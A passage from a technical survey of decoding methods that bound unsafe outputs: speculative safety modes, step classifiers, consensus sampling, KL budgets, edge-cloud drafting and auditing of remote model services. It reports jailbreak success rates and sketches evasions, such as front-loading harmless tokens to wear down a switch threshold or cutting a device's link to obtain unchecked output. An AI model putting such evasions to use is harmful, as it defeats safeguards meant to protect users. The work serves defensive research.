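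Suppose a jailbreak makes the large model comply with probability 0.90, while the small model complies with probability 0.05. In the first mode, the combined scores are 0.645 for complying and 0.355 for refusing, so greedy decoding complies. In the second mode, the scores are 0.22 and 0.78, so it refuses. The system always begins in the first mode and may write seven harmful tokens before it can switch, so the small model must be able to recover from a bad start.

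#### Results against attacks

The main test was a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and the model continues from there. Wang and colleagues used 330 harmful requests and had an AI judge rate the responses. With 20 prefilled tokens, the results were:

| Model | Attack success, original | Attack success, with the method | School math, original | School math, with the method |
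|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2% | 5.8% | 15.9% | 13.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% | 5.5% | 32.3% | 26.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8% | 10.3% | 24.6% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% | 5.9% | 81.8% | 75.2% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the small model was a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Training the 8-billion-parameter model itself reduced attack success further, to 1.5%, but its math score fell sharply, to 10.3%. The combined system also seldom became overcautious. Llama 2 7B's rate of false refusals on harmless questions that sound dangerous rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%.

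Time per token fell by 29% for Llama 2 13B, but by only 11% for Llama 2 7B and 8% for Vicuna 7B, which are closer in size to the draft model.

The method made other jailbreaks less successful against Vicuna, but it was not the best defense. GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply, succeeded 86% of the time without a defense and 10% with this one. PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request, had its success rate fall from 80% to 18%. SafeDecoding, an earlier defense that steers with a fine-tuned copy of the large model, reduced the two rates to 0% and 4%, though it slowed generation slightly. Each rate is based on 50 requests.

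An attacker might also exploit the switch. The match ratio needed to avoid a switch starts at 0.6, and the software lowers it by 0.1 each time the mode stays the same. After 42 tokens without a switch, the required ratio reaches zero, and the safer mode can start only if no drafted token matches, if it can start at all. A jailbreak that first elicits 50 harmless tokens could therefore reach the harmful part after this protection has nearly vanished. None of the attacks in the study was designed to do this.

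#### What is exact about this method

The software chooses every token from the combined distribution and keeps a drafted token only if it matches that choice, so the output is exactly what the combined system would produce without speculation. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so anyone with both models and the settings could recompute each choice, including the switches between modes.

That exactness doesn't mean the large model's safety test results apply to the combined system, which is a new target. The evidence that the combined system is safer comes from the attack results. Unlike in ordinary speculative decoding, the draft model also needs to be trustworthy, because it has 80% of the weight in the safer mode. A harmful draft model would largely determine what the system writes.

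### Checking each step for harm

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained classifier instead of a second model's probabilities. The draft model writes a whole step of reasoning, usually a line of text, and the target model processes it together with a request to rate its quality from 0 to 9. The most probable digit is the quality score. In the same pass, a small network attached to the target model computes a safety score between 0 and 1 from the target model's internal state at the end of the step.

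The software keeps a step that scores high enough on both measures. If the step is safe but poor, the target model rewrites it. If the safety score is too low, the software removes the step, inserts a reminder to check for harm and refuse if necessary, and has the draft model write several alternatives. It uses the one with the highest safety score. Xu and colleagues prefer this to an automatic refusal because the classifier sometimes flags harmless steps, and a second attempt can still produce a useful answer.

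The safety network was trained on both models' responses to harmful and harmless requests, cut into steps. Another AI model, Qwen3Guard, labeled the text up to each step as safe or unsafe, so the safety network learns to imitate Qwen3Guard's judgments, including its mistakes.

The main experiments in *SafeSpec* used Qwen3-32B as the target model and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the draft model. The paper reports that attack success rates fell by 15% and that harmless tasks still ran 2.06 times as fast as normal. Adding existing prompt-based defenses to a speculative system left attack success above 30%.

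#### Why resampling gives no guarantee

Xu and colleagues argue that jailbreaks make safe continuations less likely but seldom impossible. If each new attempt has a probability s of passing the safety check, the chance that at least one of K attempts passes is:

1 − (1 − s)^K

With s = 0.2 and eight attempts, the chance is 83%. The reminder and the removal of the harmful step are meant to raise s so that fewer attempts are needed.

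The formula counts a step as safe if the classifier passes it. Suppose that 20% of the new attempts are harmless, and that the classifier passes all of those and 5% of the harmful ones. Then 17% of the steps that pass are harmful. If a stronger jailbreak leaves only 1% of attempts harmless, 83% of the steps that pass are harmful, although the classifier is as accurate as before. More attempts make it more likely that at least one passes, but if the software chose at random among the passing steps, the share of harmful ones would stay the same. Choosing the highest-scoring step helps only if the classifier ranks harmless steps above the harmful ones it passes.

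The system can also output a step that fails the check. After a set number of retries, it uses the best-scoring candidate, even if the score is below the threshold. A designer could prevent this by making the system refuse at that point, but this would cause more false refusals.

Even when the safety network flags nothing, the output doesn't follow the target model's distribution. The target rates whole steps instead of testing tokens against its own probabilities, so most of the text can come from the draft model if its steps get good ratings. An operator therefore can't assume the target's safety results apply to this system, and has to measure how often the safety network misses harmful steps, including under attacks designed to evade it.

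## Bounding how much more likely an unsafe output can become

A system that mixes in another model's text can't promise the target's exact rate of unsafe responses, but it might promise not to exceed that rate by more than a known factor. A ratio bound is a promise of this kind. Let p be a reference model's distribution over complete responses to a prompt x. A system satisfies a ratio bound with factor R if, for every set U of responses,

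P_system(U | x) ≤ R · p(U | x)

If no single response is more than R times as probable as under the reference, summing over the responses in U gives the inequality. This works for any set U, so the bound covers kinds of harm that nobody has defined, as exactness does. It also remains useful for rare harms, unlike an additive bound. However, the reference must already be fairly safe. If it produces unsafe responses 20% of the time, a factor of 5 allows them 100% of the time.

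### Why a bound on each token is not enough

With a lenience of ℓ, no token can be more than 1/ℓ times as probable as under the target model. These factors multiply, so a response of n tokens can be up to ℓ^(−n) times as probable. For ℓ = 0.5 and n = 20, that is 2^20, or about a million.

A system can reach this limit. Suppose the target gives each token of a 20-token harmful instruction a probability of 0.5, while the draft model always writes the instruction. The target alone would write it about once in a million attempts. The lenient test keeps each drafted token with probability min(1, 0.5/(0.5 · 1)) = 1, so the system writes the instruction every time.

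To limit the factor to 2 over 200 tokens, a fixed lenience would have to be about 0.9965, which is almost the exact rule. A designer could instead set a budget for the whole response, for example by using a lenience of 0.5 at no more than three positions and the exact rule everywhere else. No response could then be more than 2^3 = 8 times as probable as under the target. This bound holds only if the software chooses the three positions using the text so far, before it sees the drafted tokens.

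### Filtering complete responses

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, built a filter for whole responses to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works. Their reference for a given work is a model trained without it. They call a system k-near access-free if, for every protected work, each response is at most 2^k times as probable as under a model that had no access to that work. (They also define a weaker version based on averages.)

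Training a separate reference model for every work would take too much compute, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two and train one model on each half. If each work appears in only one half, one of the models was not trained on it and is safe for that work. A system that satisfies the ratio bound relative to both models therefore satisfies it relative to a safe model for every work, and nobody needs to know which model that is.

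Their algorithm, CP-k, can filter the output of any model, including one trained on all the data. Let q be that model's distribution and p₁ and p₂ those of the two references:

1. Draw a complete response y from q.
2. Return y if q(y | x) ≤ 2^k · pᵢ(y | x) for both references.
3. Otherwise discard y and start again.

Let ν be the probability that a draw passes. Discarding the failures and drawing again divides the probability of every passing response by ν, so for each reference

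P_system(y | x) = q(y | x) / ν ≤ (2^k / ν) · pᵢ(y | x)

The factor is therefore 2^k/ν. On average the software needs 1/ν draws, and all the models have to score each one.

A smoother version keeps y with probability min(1, 2^k · pᵢ(y | x)/q(y | x)), using whichever reference gives the lower value. With k = 0 and a single reference, this is the acceptance step of speculative decoding applied to a whole response. After a rejection, however, the software draws again from q instead of drawing a replacement from the residual distribution. If the three tokens of the earlier example were complete responses, every output would be an accepted draft, and compliance would be 1/0.70 = 1.43 times as frequent as under the reference. Without the residual distribution, the output no longer follows the reference distribution exactly, but no response can become more than 1/ν times as likely as under the reference.

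#### Why copyright is an easier case than safety

To test CP-k, Vyas and colleagues trained image models on 50,000 small photographs plus many copies of two extra images. The copies made up about 2% of the data. With k = 500, the filter discarded 3.5% of the generated images. None of 2,000 images from the filtered model was a copy of either extra image.

The proven factor in this experiment is about 2^501, a number with 151 digits. Vyas and colleagues argue that the bound may still be meaningful, because a model without access would generate any particular image with a probability of only about 2^(−7680). Multiplying that by 2^501 still gives less than 2^(−7000). In a similar language experiment, they trained two 350-million-parameter models on separate parts of a collection of web text and combined them token by token. The bound averaged 0.228 bits per token, about 7% of the entropy of the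 text. At that average, the factor for a 200-token response would be about 50 trillion, but a particular 200-token passage would still be extremely improbable.

The same factors are useless for most safety purposes. A model can word instructions for a weapon in countless ways, so their total probability doesn't shrink toward zero as responses get longer. If the reference produces them once in a million responses, any factor above a million allows the system to produce them every time.

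Redrawing until something passes can also return a text that the reference would almost never write. Suppose q always outputs a memorized text that the reference would write once in a billion times. The smooth test with k = 0 passes each draw with a probability of one in a billion, so software that keeps redrawing eventually returns the text. The bound still holds, but ν is so small that the factor is a billion.

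### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid this problem by limiting the number of draws and returning no response if they all fail. Their method uses m models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It runs for up to R rounds:

1. Pick one of the m models at random and draw a complete response y from it.
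2. Compute the probability that each of the m models gives to y.
3. Return y with probability (average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all m).

If no round returns a response, the system abstains, which counts as safe. If a response is likely only under an unsafe model, the average of its s smallest probabilities is low, so it rarely passes.

The proof that R limits the risk is short. In any round, the software proposes y with a probability equal to the average over all m models. Multiplying this by the probability in step 3 cancels the average and leaves

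Pr(a given round returns y) = g(y), where g(y) is the average of the s smallest probabilities

There are at most R rounds, so the system outputs y with probability at most R · g(y). Now take any fixed group of s models. At every y, the s smallest probabilities have an average no larger than that group's average. Adding up over all y in an unsafe set U gives

P_system(U) ≤ R · (average of pᵢ(U) over the group)

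This bound holds for every group of s models, including the s safest with respect to U, even if the other m − s models are faulty or hostile. Kalai and colleagues call this property R-robustness. By contrast, if the software picked one of three models at random and returned its response, a single hostile model would control the response a third of the time.

Kalai and colleagues also explain the factor with an equivalent description. The output has the same distribution as if someone drew R responses from the safe models and an adversary then chose one of them or none. The adversary can choose an unsafe response only if at least one of the R draws is unsafe, and the probability of that is at most R times the probability for a single draw. The choice among R + 1 options also carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information, which limits how much hidden information an unsafe model can put in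 a response. With R = 5, the limit is about 2.6 bits.

As in speculative decoding, the bound holds only if the probabilities in the test are the ones from which the software really draws.

#### The cost is abstention

Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all responses, which is the chance that a round succeeds. The system abstains if all R rounds fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R. If two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by at least 0.2, then Z is at least 0.1. In that case, the system abstains at most 35% of the time with ten rounds, and it takes 44 rounds to guarantee a rate below 1%. More rounds mean fewer abstentions but a weaker bound on risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method could improve on both at once for the same set of models, when risk is measured for the worst-case choice of which models are safe.

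If there are at least as many unsafe models as safe ones, the unsafe models can make the system abstain every time by giving zero probability to everything the safe models write, but they can't make it less safe.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on an image model, Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources were ordinary samples from the model, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in each picture. A random choice among the sources would return one of these pictures a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such pictures on 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The formula predicts rates of about 50% and 6%, and the observed rates are consistent with these given only 30 prompts.

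This was an easy test because the two safe sources had the same distribution, so they overlapped completely, and the hostile source put all its probability on its own picture. With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate extends to 12%. The test shows that the algorithm works as proved, but it doesn't show that real models overlap enough for the algorithm to be useful.

#### A compressed model and its original

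The method can also run with two models, an original with distribution p and a compressed copy with distribution q, and s = 1. Each round then outputs a response y with probability min(p(y), q(y)), and Z is the overlap of the two distributions, 1 − TV(p, q), measured over whole responses. If the overlap is 0.4 and R = 5, the system abstains 0.6^5 ≈ 7.8% of the time, and any kind of unsafe response is at most five times as probable as under the safer of the two models.

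The factor is at most about 2.3, not five, because the system outputs y with probability min(p(y), q(y)) · (1 − 0.6^5)/0.4. Even with unlimited rounds, it cannot exceed 1/0.4 = 2.5.

As described, the software draws half of the responses from the original model, which has to generate them one token at a time. With two models, the software can instead draw every response from the compressed copy and keep it with probability min(1, p(y)/q(y)). Each round still outputs y with probability min(p(y), q(y)), but the original model only scores complete responses, each in a single pass. This is the smooth filter of Vyas and colleagues with k = 0 and a limit on the number of draws.

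The bound helps when only one of the two models is unsafe. If quantization has destroyed the copy's tendency to refuse, or if someone built the original to misbehave once quantized, the original limits how likely an unsafe output can become. If the original has a hidden trigger that compression removed, the copy sets the limit. But a jailbreak that works on the original will often work on its copy too, and then both models give the harmful response a high probability. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about jailbreaks that work on many models at once.

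The larger difficulty is that whole responses rarely overlap by as much as 0.4. If a compressed copy has the 95% acceptance rate used earlier, and differences are independent at each position, the overlap is about 0.4 for an 18-token response but only about 1 in 28,500 for a 200-token one. For the 200-token response, five rounds would almost always end in abstention. Reducing the abstention rate to 7.8% would take about 73,000 rounds and raise the factor to about 26,000.

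Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even well-behaved language models may overlap very little on long text. They expect the method to work better for short or tightly specified outputs, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula, and they suggest training models to stay close to a common reference. They also describe a version that multiplies the chance of acceptance by up to 2^L, which reduces abstention but raises the guaranteed bound to 2^L · R.

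#### Removing the abstentions

Reliable Consensus Sampling, a variant proposed in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), always returns a response. If all R rounds fail, it takes the rejected candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities and returns the one to which the models outside the s lowest give the most total probability. The price is an extra term in the bound:

P_system(U) ≤ R · (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ(U)

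Here ρ(U) is the probability that a response chosen in this way is unsafe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats the extra term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. It does shrink that way for a fixed overlap, but at Z = 0.4 and R = 5 it can still be as large as 0.078, about 78,000 times a reference risk of one in a million. If the overlap is tiny, the term is close to ρ(U), and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

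The paper reports that its method raised the "safe rate" from 12.6% to 77.4%. This rate is the share of prompts that get a response drawn from a safe model, so every abstention counts against ordinary consensus sampling:

| Average over all settings | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | 12.6% | 11.7% | 75.8% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling | 77.4% | 22.6% | 0% |

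The new method is far more useful, but it also returns about twice as many responses from unsafe models per prompt. The experiments simulated the unsafe models by perturbing real models' probabilities, and didn't measure whether any response was harmful. The figures therefore show how often each model's responses are returned, which is only indirect evidence about safety.

#### One response at a time

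These bounds apply to a single response, and how they extend to many responses depends on the kind of harm. If each harmful response causes harm on its own, the expected number of harmful responses over 100 prompts is at most R times the expected number under the reference. But if a user assembles something dangerous from ten responses, the factors multiply as they do for tokens. With R = 5, a particular sequence of ten responses could become 5^10, or nearly ten million, times as probable.

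*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that this gap matters for copyright, because users can extract training works word for word from a near access-free model with a fixed series of prompts that each recover k bits. In another construction, a single prompt is enough, and it contains only a work's unprotected ideas and none of its wording. Cohen notes that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in practice. The designer of a chatbot or an agent would therefore have to set the budget for a whole conversation, which leaves less for each response.

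### Spending a divergence budget token by token

Filtering whole responses wastes a lot of work when most of them fail. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) instead steers the choice of each token so that the complete response stays within a budget. It also addresses copyright, using a small reference model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text to restrain a much more capable model trained on mixed data.

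Let p be the small model's next-token distribution and q the capable model's. At each position, the method picks the distribution closest to q whose KL divergence from p is no more than an allowance kₜ. The solution is a weighted geometric mean, in which a higher weight w brings the result closer to the reference:

next-token distribution ∝ p(x)^w · q(x)^(1−w)

The software finds the smallest w that stays within the allowance. In the three-token example, w = 0.5 gives "refuse", "comply" and "hedge" probabilities of 81%, 8.6% and 9.9%, and uses 0.066 nats of the allowance.

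The KL divergence over complete responses is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over responses, so it is at most K if the allowances add up to at most K. He et al. add two refinements that keep this guarantee. Where the models agree, the software uses little of the allowance and saves the rest for later positions. It also starts the allowance below zero if the prompt looks memorized, which it measures by averaging the five largest log-ratios of q to p among the prompt's tokens. The early tokens then come from the reference until new allowances make up the deficit, which helps because copying tends to begin near the start of a response.

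They tested six pairs of models on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, and measured accuracy on prompts that ask for short biographies. In one pair, TinyComma, a reference model with 1.8 billion parameters, restrained Llama 3.1 70B. At settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying, the results were:

| Method | Share of factual claims supported | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
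| TokenSwap, the best competing method | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

Generation took about 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone, because the reference is small. The system doesn't abstain or discard complete responses, so it avoids the main drawback of consensus sampling.

#### Why a limit on the average fails for rare events

However, this guarantee is much weaker than a ratio bound. The KL divergence is the average of ln(P_system(y)/p(y)) over the system's responses. A ratio bound with factor e^K keeps this logarithm at or below K for every response, while a KL budget of K limits only its average. A few responses can therefore be far more probable under the system than under the reference, as long as the rest have similar probabilities under both.

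To see how much this allows, let r be the reference's probability of an unsafe response and a the system's. Sorting responses into unsafe and safe can only reduce the divergence, so

a · ln(a/r) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − r)) ≤ K

The terms that don't involve r add up to at least −ln 2, which gives a simple limit:

a ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/r)

With r = 0.000001 and K = 10 nats, the limit is 10.69/13.82, or about 0.77. A ratio bound with the same budget would allow at most e^10 · 0.000001, or 0.022. The table compares the two kinds of guarantee for smaller budgets as well, solving the full inequality for the KL column:

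| Budget (nats) | Highest unsafe rate, ratio bound | Highest unsafe rate, KL bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.0000027 | 0.095 |
| 0.01 | 0.00000101 | 0.0016 |

A system can reach the values in the last column by moving probability from safe to unsafe responses while keeping the proportions within each group the same. Even a budget of 0.01 nats for the whole response would let unsafe responses become about 1,600 times as frequent. The smallest budget that He and colleagues tested was 0.1 per token, or 20 for a 200-token response.

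Vyas and colleagues show when a KL bound is nearly as good as a ratio bound. If the log-ratio exceeds its average by more than a small margin with probability at most δ, the ratio bound holds with a slightly larger factor plus δ. If a harm has a one-in-a-million probability, δ would have to be about that small, and an operator would need a very large number of responses to confirm it.

He and colleagues also tried a version of their method that limits the maximum ratio instead of the average. At comparable levels of copying, it produced more fluent but less factual text. A designer who needs a guarantee about rare events should use this version, with a far smaller budget. A total budget of 20 nats would allow an output to become e^20, or about 485 million, times more likely. Limiting the increase to a factor of 5 leaves only 1.6 nats for the whole response, or 0.008 per token over 200 tokens.

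### Constraints that a program can check

All these bounds are meant for harms that nobody can reliably recognize in a finished response. A program can recognize some other harms, for example by checking whether a response contains a password from a given list or whether a command would delete files outside a permitted folder. The system can rule out those unsafe sets completely.

The natural target is the original distribution with the forbidden responses removed and the rest scaled up:

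p(y | y is not in U) = p(y) / (1 − p(U))

Conditioning the model's distribution on following the rule gives forbidden responses probability zero and makes every other event at most 1/(1 − p(U)) times as probable as before, where p(U) is the probability that the original model breaks the rule. If it does so 2% of the time, that factor is about 1.02. To sample from the conditioned distribution, the software draws responses from the original model until one follows the rule. This takes few attempts if violations are rare, but it takes 1,000 on average if only one response in 1,000 follows the rule.

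Blocking forbidden tokens as they come up is faster, but it can distort the distribution. Suppose a model begins with "A" or "B" with equal probability, and that 99% of the continuations of "A" break the rule while none of the continuations of "B" do. Only about 1% of permitted responses begin with "A". But if the software blocks the forbidden continuations only after the model has written "A", half of the responses begin with "A". The permitted responses that begin with "A" become 100 times as probable as under the original model, so this method satisfies the constraint but has no useful ratio bound.

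*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that training a token-by-token model can't in general reach the ideal distribution exactly. Its method, GUARD, therefore trains a second model to satisfy the constraint more often and discards any response that still breaks it, so the output always satisfies the constraint. The closer the trained model is to the ideal distribution, the fewer attempts GUARD needs and the less it distorts the output. The experiments required text to include a given word, or stories to move from a negative opening to a positive ending.

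An operator can apply the same check to a compressed model without having the original. Every response will satisfy the constraint, but the permitted responses may differ from the original's by any amount. The guarantee also depends on the checker being correct, so a classifier that estimates harm can't provide it.

### When exact correction is the better choice

A serious objection to using a ratio bound for compressed models is that computing p(y)/q(y) requires the original model to score every token of every response. In speculative decoding the original model does the same work, but the output follows its distribution exactly, without abstentions.

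Suppose the average distance between a compressed model and its original is 0.0046 at each position of a 200-token response. If the differences compound independently, the two distributions over whole responses overlap by about 0.4. Filtering with up to five rounds then takes an average of 2.3 drafts and 2.3 scoring passes, fails to answer 7.8% of the time, and can make an unsafe output up to 2.3 times as likely as under the original. With the exact rule, the average number of corrections is the sum of the distances, or about 0.9 per response. If the compressed model drafts to the end each time, the original needs about 1.9 passes, and the later ones cover only the part of the response after the correction. The exact rule therefore takes less computation than filtering and leaves the probability of an unsafe output unchanged.

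Ratio bounds make more sense when corrections are slow, for example when the original runs on a distant server and every correction adds a round trip. Drawing a replacement token also requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at that position, while the filter needs only the probability that each model gives to the finished response. With the filter, a short answer from a device could need only one exchange in most cases. A budget of a few lenient positions would also avoid a few corrections per response, but no more than the budget allows.

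The case for a bound is stronger when the reference differs from the model whose abilities the operator wants. Exact correction toward TinyComma would produce TinyComma's text, in which 9% of factual claims are supported. He et al. raised that share to 53% by allowing a limited departure from the reference. The case is also stronger when the original model might contain a backdoor, because speculative decoding would reproduce the backdoor faithfully. Consensus sampling with independently developed models would suppress it unless more than m − s of them shared it. In both cases the operator accepts a weaker guarantee because no single model is both capable enough and trusted enough to serve as the target.

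## Checking a compressed deployment without running the original on every token

Speculative decoding and ratio bounds relative to the original both need the original model to score every token. Many operators compress a model because their hardware can't hold the original, so they can't run that check on their own. The provider of a remote service may have the original, but its customers see only text and can't tell which model wrote it.

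A device with a network connection can send its drafts to a server that holds the original model, but the original then still scores every token. Running the original on only a fraction of the output requires an audit, which samples finished responses and checks whether the specified model would have produced them. Correcting drafts on the server stops departures from the original before the user sees them, while an audit detects them afterwards. Neither method shows that the original is safe.

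### Drafting on a device and correcting on a server

The device runs the draft model, which can be a compressed copy of the original, and sends each block of drafted tokens to the server. The server tests them as usual and reports how many it accepted. The guarantee holds as long as the device shows the user only accepted tokens and correctly drawn replacements.

The server could also generate the whole response itself, with the same guarantee, but drafting on the device reduces the server's work. With five drafted tokens per pass and an acceptance rate of 80%, the server makes 27% as many passes as it would alone. Drafting on the device doesn't improve privacy, because the server still processes all the text.

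#### How much data the two machines exchange

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AsymSpec*, calculated that uploading the draft model's full distributions for four positions takes 0.98 to 1.16 mebibytes, because each distribution covers a vocabulary of 128,000 to 152,000 tokens. The reply takes 64 bytes. On an uplink of 10 megabits per second, the 1.16-mebibyte upload would take about a second.

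The acceptance test uses only p(x) and q(x) for the drafted token x, so the device can send each token with a single probability instead of all of q. *A Pipelined Collaborative Speculative Decoding Framework for Efficient Edge-Cloud LLM Inference* (2026) puts this message at under 50 bytes per round. The rest of q matters only after a rejection, when the replacement has to come from the residual distribution. Computing that distribution requires both p, which is on the server, and q, which is on the device. Both systems send information about p to the device, because downloads are usually faster than uploads.

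Sending only the most probable tokens under p saves more traffic, but it can leave out the tokens that make up the residual distribution. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 and spreads the other 0.05 over thousands of tokens, while the draft gives the same two tokens 0.92 and 0.08 and the rest zero. The top two tokens cover 95% of the original's distribution, but the residual distribution lies entirely on the others.

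Yang and colleagues therefore have the device calculate how far the shortened residual distribution could be from the exact one. If the error would exceed an allowance for the response, the server sends more tokens or switches to an exact method. The output is exact when the allowance is zero. A positive allowance limits only the total variation distance, which does little to limit rare harms.

If the device draws the replacement tokens, the server relies on it to draw them correctly. A server that must guarantee the text can draw them itself and ignore the device's reported probabilities, which a tampered device could falsify. The device then sends only its tokens, at about 18 bits each, and the original model accepts fewer of them.

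#### Why the device must round before it draws

The device can also upload all of q in rounded form, so the server can draw the replacement without another exchange. The output is then exact only if the device rounds the probabilities before drawing the token. Suppose the draft gives "refuse", "comply" and "hedge" probabilities of 0.86, 0.04 and 0.10, and the device rounds them to 0.9, 0 and 0.1. The original's probabilities are 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, as before.

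If the device draws from the unrounded distribution, it proposes "comply" 4% of the time. The probability reported to the server for that token is zero, so the ratio p/q is infinite and the server always accepts the token. The server also rejects "hedge" in 2% of cases and always replaces it with "comply", because the residual distribution computed from the rounded probabilities puts all its weight on "comply". Together, the accepted proposals and the replacements triple the rate of compliance from 2% to 6%. If the device draws from the rounded distribution instead, it never proposes "comply", and the replacements supply that token exactly 2% of the time.

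Some earlier systems rounded the draft distribution q after drawing tokens from it. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantize-Sample-and-Verify* that rounding q before drawing preserves the original model's output distribution, however coarse the rounding. The proof is short because the rounded distribution replaces q in the usual theorem.

They round each probability to a multiple of 1/ℓ, so the device only has to tell the server which of the possible distributions it used. For a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes

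bits per distribution = ⌈log₂ C(ℓ + V − 1, V − 1)⌉

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 151,936 tokens and ℓ = 100, that is about 150 bytes, compared with 304 kilobytes for unrounded 16-bit probabilities. At 40 kilobits per second, the slower of the two speeds in their simulations, sending one distribution would take 30 milliseconds instead of a minute. Coarser rounding saves more traffic, but it usually moves the draft away from the original and so causes more rejections.

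#### Delay

Networks add a delay to every round. Yang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to draft for a 32-billion-parameter one, and measured total latencies of 1.74, 2.54 and 9.73 seconds on three progressively weaker networks. Communication and waiting made up more than 85% of that latency on all three.

The time for a round is the sum of its parts:

time per round = γ · (draft time per token) + upload + one target pass + download

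*Speculation at a Distance* (2026) divides the time per round by the average number of tokens per round to get the time per token. Zhang and colleagues give typical times per token of 32 milliseconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 5 milliseconds for a 125-million-parameter one, both on an Nvidia A100. With five drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, a round yields an average of 3.69 tokens and takes 57 milliseconds plus the network delay. The server alone would need 118 milliseconds to generate 3.69 tokens. It could also stream them, so the network would delay only the first. Drafting on the device is therefore faster only if the network adds less than about 61 milliseconds per round. A phone would draft more slowly than an A100, which lowers that limit.

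The device can draft ahead while it waits, but this work is useful only if the server accepts the whole previous block and the device correctly guesses the extra token that the server adds. At an acceptance rate of 80% per token, the server accepts all five tokens in a block 33% of the time. *Fast and Cost-effective Speculative Edge-Cloud Decoding with Early Exits* (2025) improves the device's guess by using early results from the full model's intermediate layers. The full model still checks every token, so the output is the same as in standard speculative decoding.

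Yang and colleagues have the device work on other users' requests while one request waits. They report 2.82 to 28 times as many tokens per second as the strongest competing system. This helps a gateway shared by many users, but a phone with one conversation has no other requests to work on.

#### When the link fails

If the server stops responding, the device can wait or continue with the compressed draft model alone. The original model's test results don't apply to text generated this way. If a device generates 1% of its responses offline, and the compressed model is 100 times as likely as the original to give an unsafe response, the overall rate of unsafe responses roughly doubles.

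When the link returns, the server can check the offline text in one pass if the device has kept the tokens and their draft probabilities. But at an acceptance rate of 95% per token, a 20-token passage is accepted in full only 36% of the time, and the user may already have acted on the part that fails. A cautious design would mark offline text as unchecked and delay actions that can't be undone, such as a payment, until the server has accepted the tokens that trigger them. The guarantee holds only if the device stops generating when the link fails. If it continues, someone who wants the compressed model's answer can cut the link on purpose.

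### Auditing a remote service

Services that offer the same model can behave quite differently. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) tested 19 services that run OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. They compared each service's output distributions on 1,024 fixed prompts with those of a reference service and converted the difference into a fidelity score, where 100 means identical distributions. The 13 services that used the 16-bit BF16 format averaged 99.7, while the six that used the 8-bit FP8 format or carried a label such as "Turbo" averaged 92.1. Those six also scored 5.5 points lower on a set of math problems and 9.0 points lower on the AIME math competition.

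The providers had labeled these six versions themselves, so the study shows that the score can separate known cases, but not that it would catch a provider who hides the change. The reference was another company's service because the model's developer doesn't offer one. The paper reports the widest gap on AIME inconsistently, as 12.5 points in the text and 9.5 in a table. None of the reported scores measures refusal.

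#### Token-DiFR: predicting the provider's tokens

Sampling is random, so an honest provider can return many different texts for the same prompt. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of this freedom by fixing the random numbers in advance. The provider and the auditor agree on a seed, which determines a noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every position. At temperature T, the software outputs the token with the highest sum

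logit + T · noise

If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, each token still has its normal probability when averaged over seeds, but a known seed almost fully determines which token is sampled.

The auditor runs a trusted copy of the specified model over the prompt and the finished response in a single pass. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that such a pass processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. At each position, the auditor adds to the logits the same noise the provider used in sampling. The Token-DiFR score is the highest resulting sum minus the sum for the provider's token, so it is zero if that token has the highest sum.

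Suppose "refuse" has a logit of 2.0 and "comply" has a logit of 0, the temperature is 1, and the seed produces noise of 0.3 for "refuse" and 1.1 for "comply". The sums are 2.3 and 1.1, so the auditor expects "refuse". If the provider's text contains "comply" instead, the score is 1.2, a gap that rounding would seldom produce. Without the seed, the auditor would know only that "comply" has a probability of 12%, and could not conclude anything from its appearance.

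In the experiments, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the prediction. A quantized model also matches at most positions, so the auditor averages the scores over many tokens. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from the altered model scores higher than a batch from an honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The stricter version in the table counts only thresholds that falsely flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. The results are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to audit:

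| Tokens in batch | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, strict AUC | 8-bit cache, AUC | 8-bit cache, strict AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |

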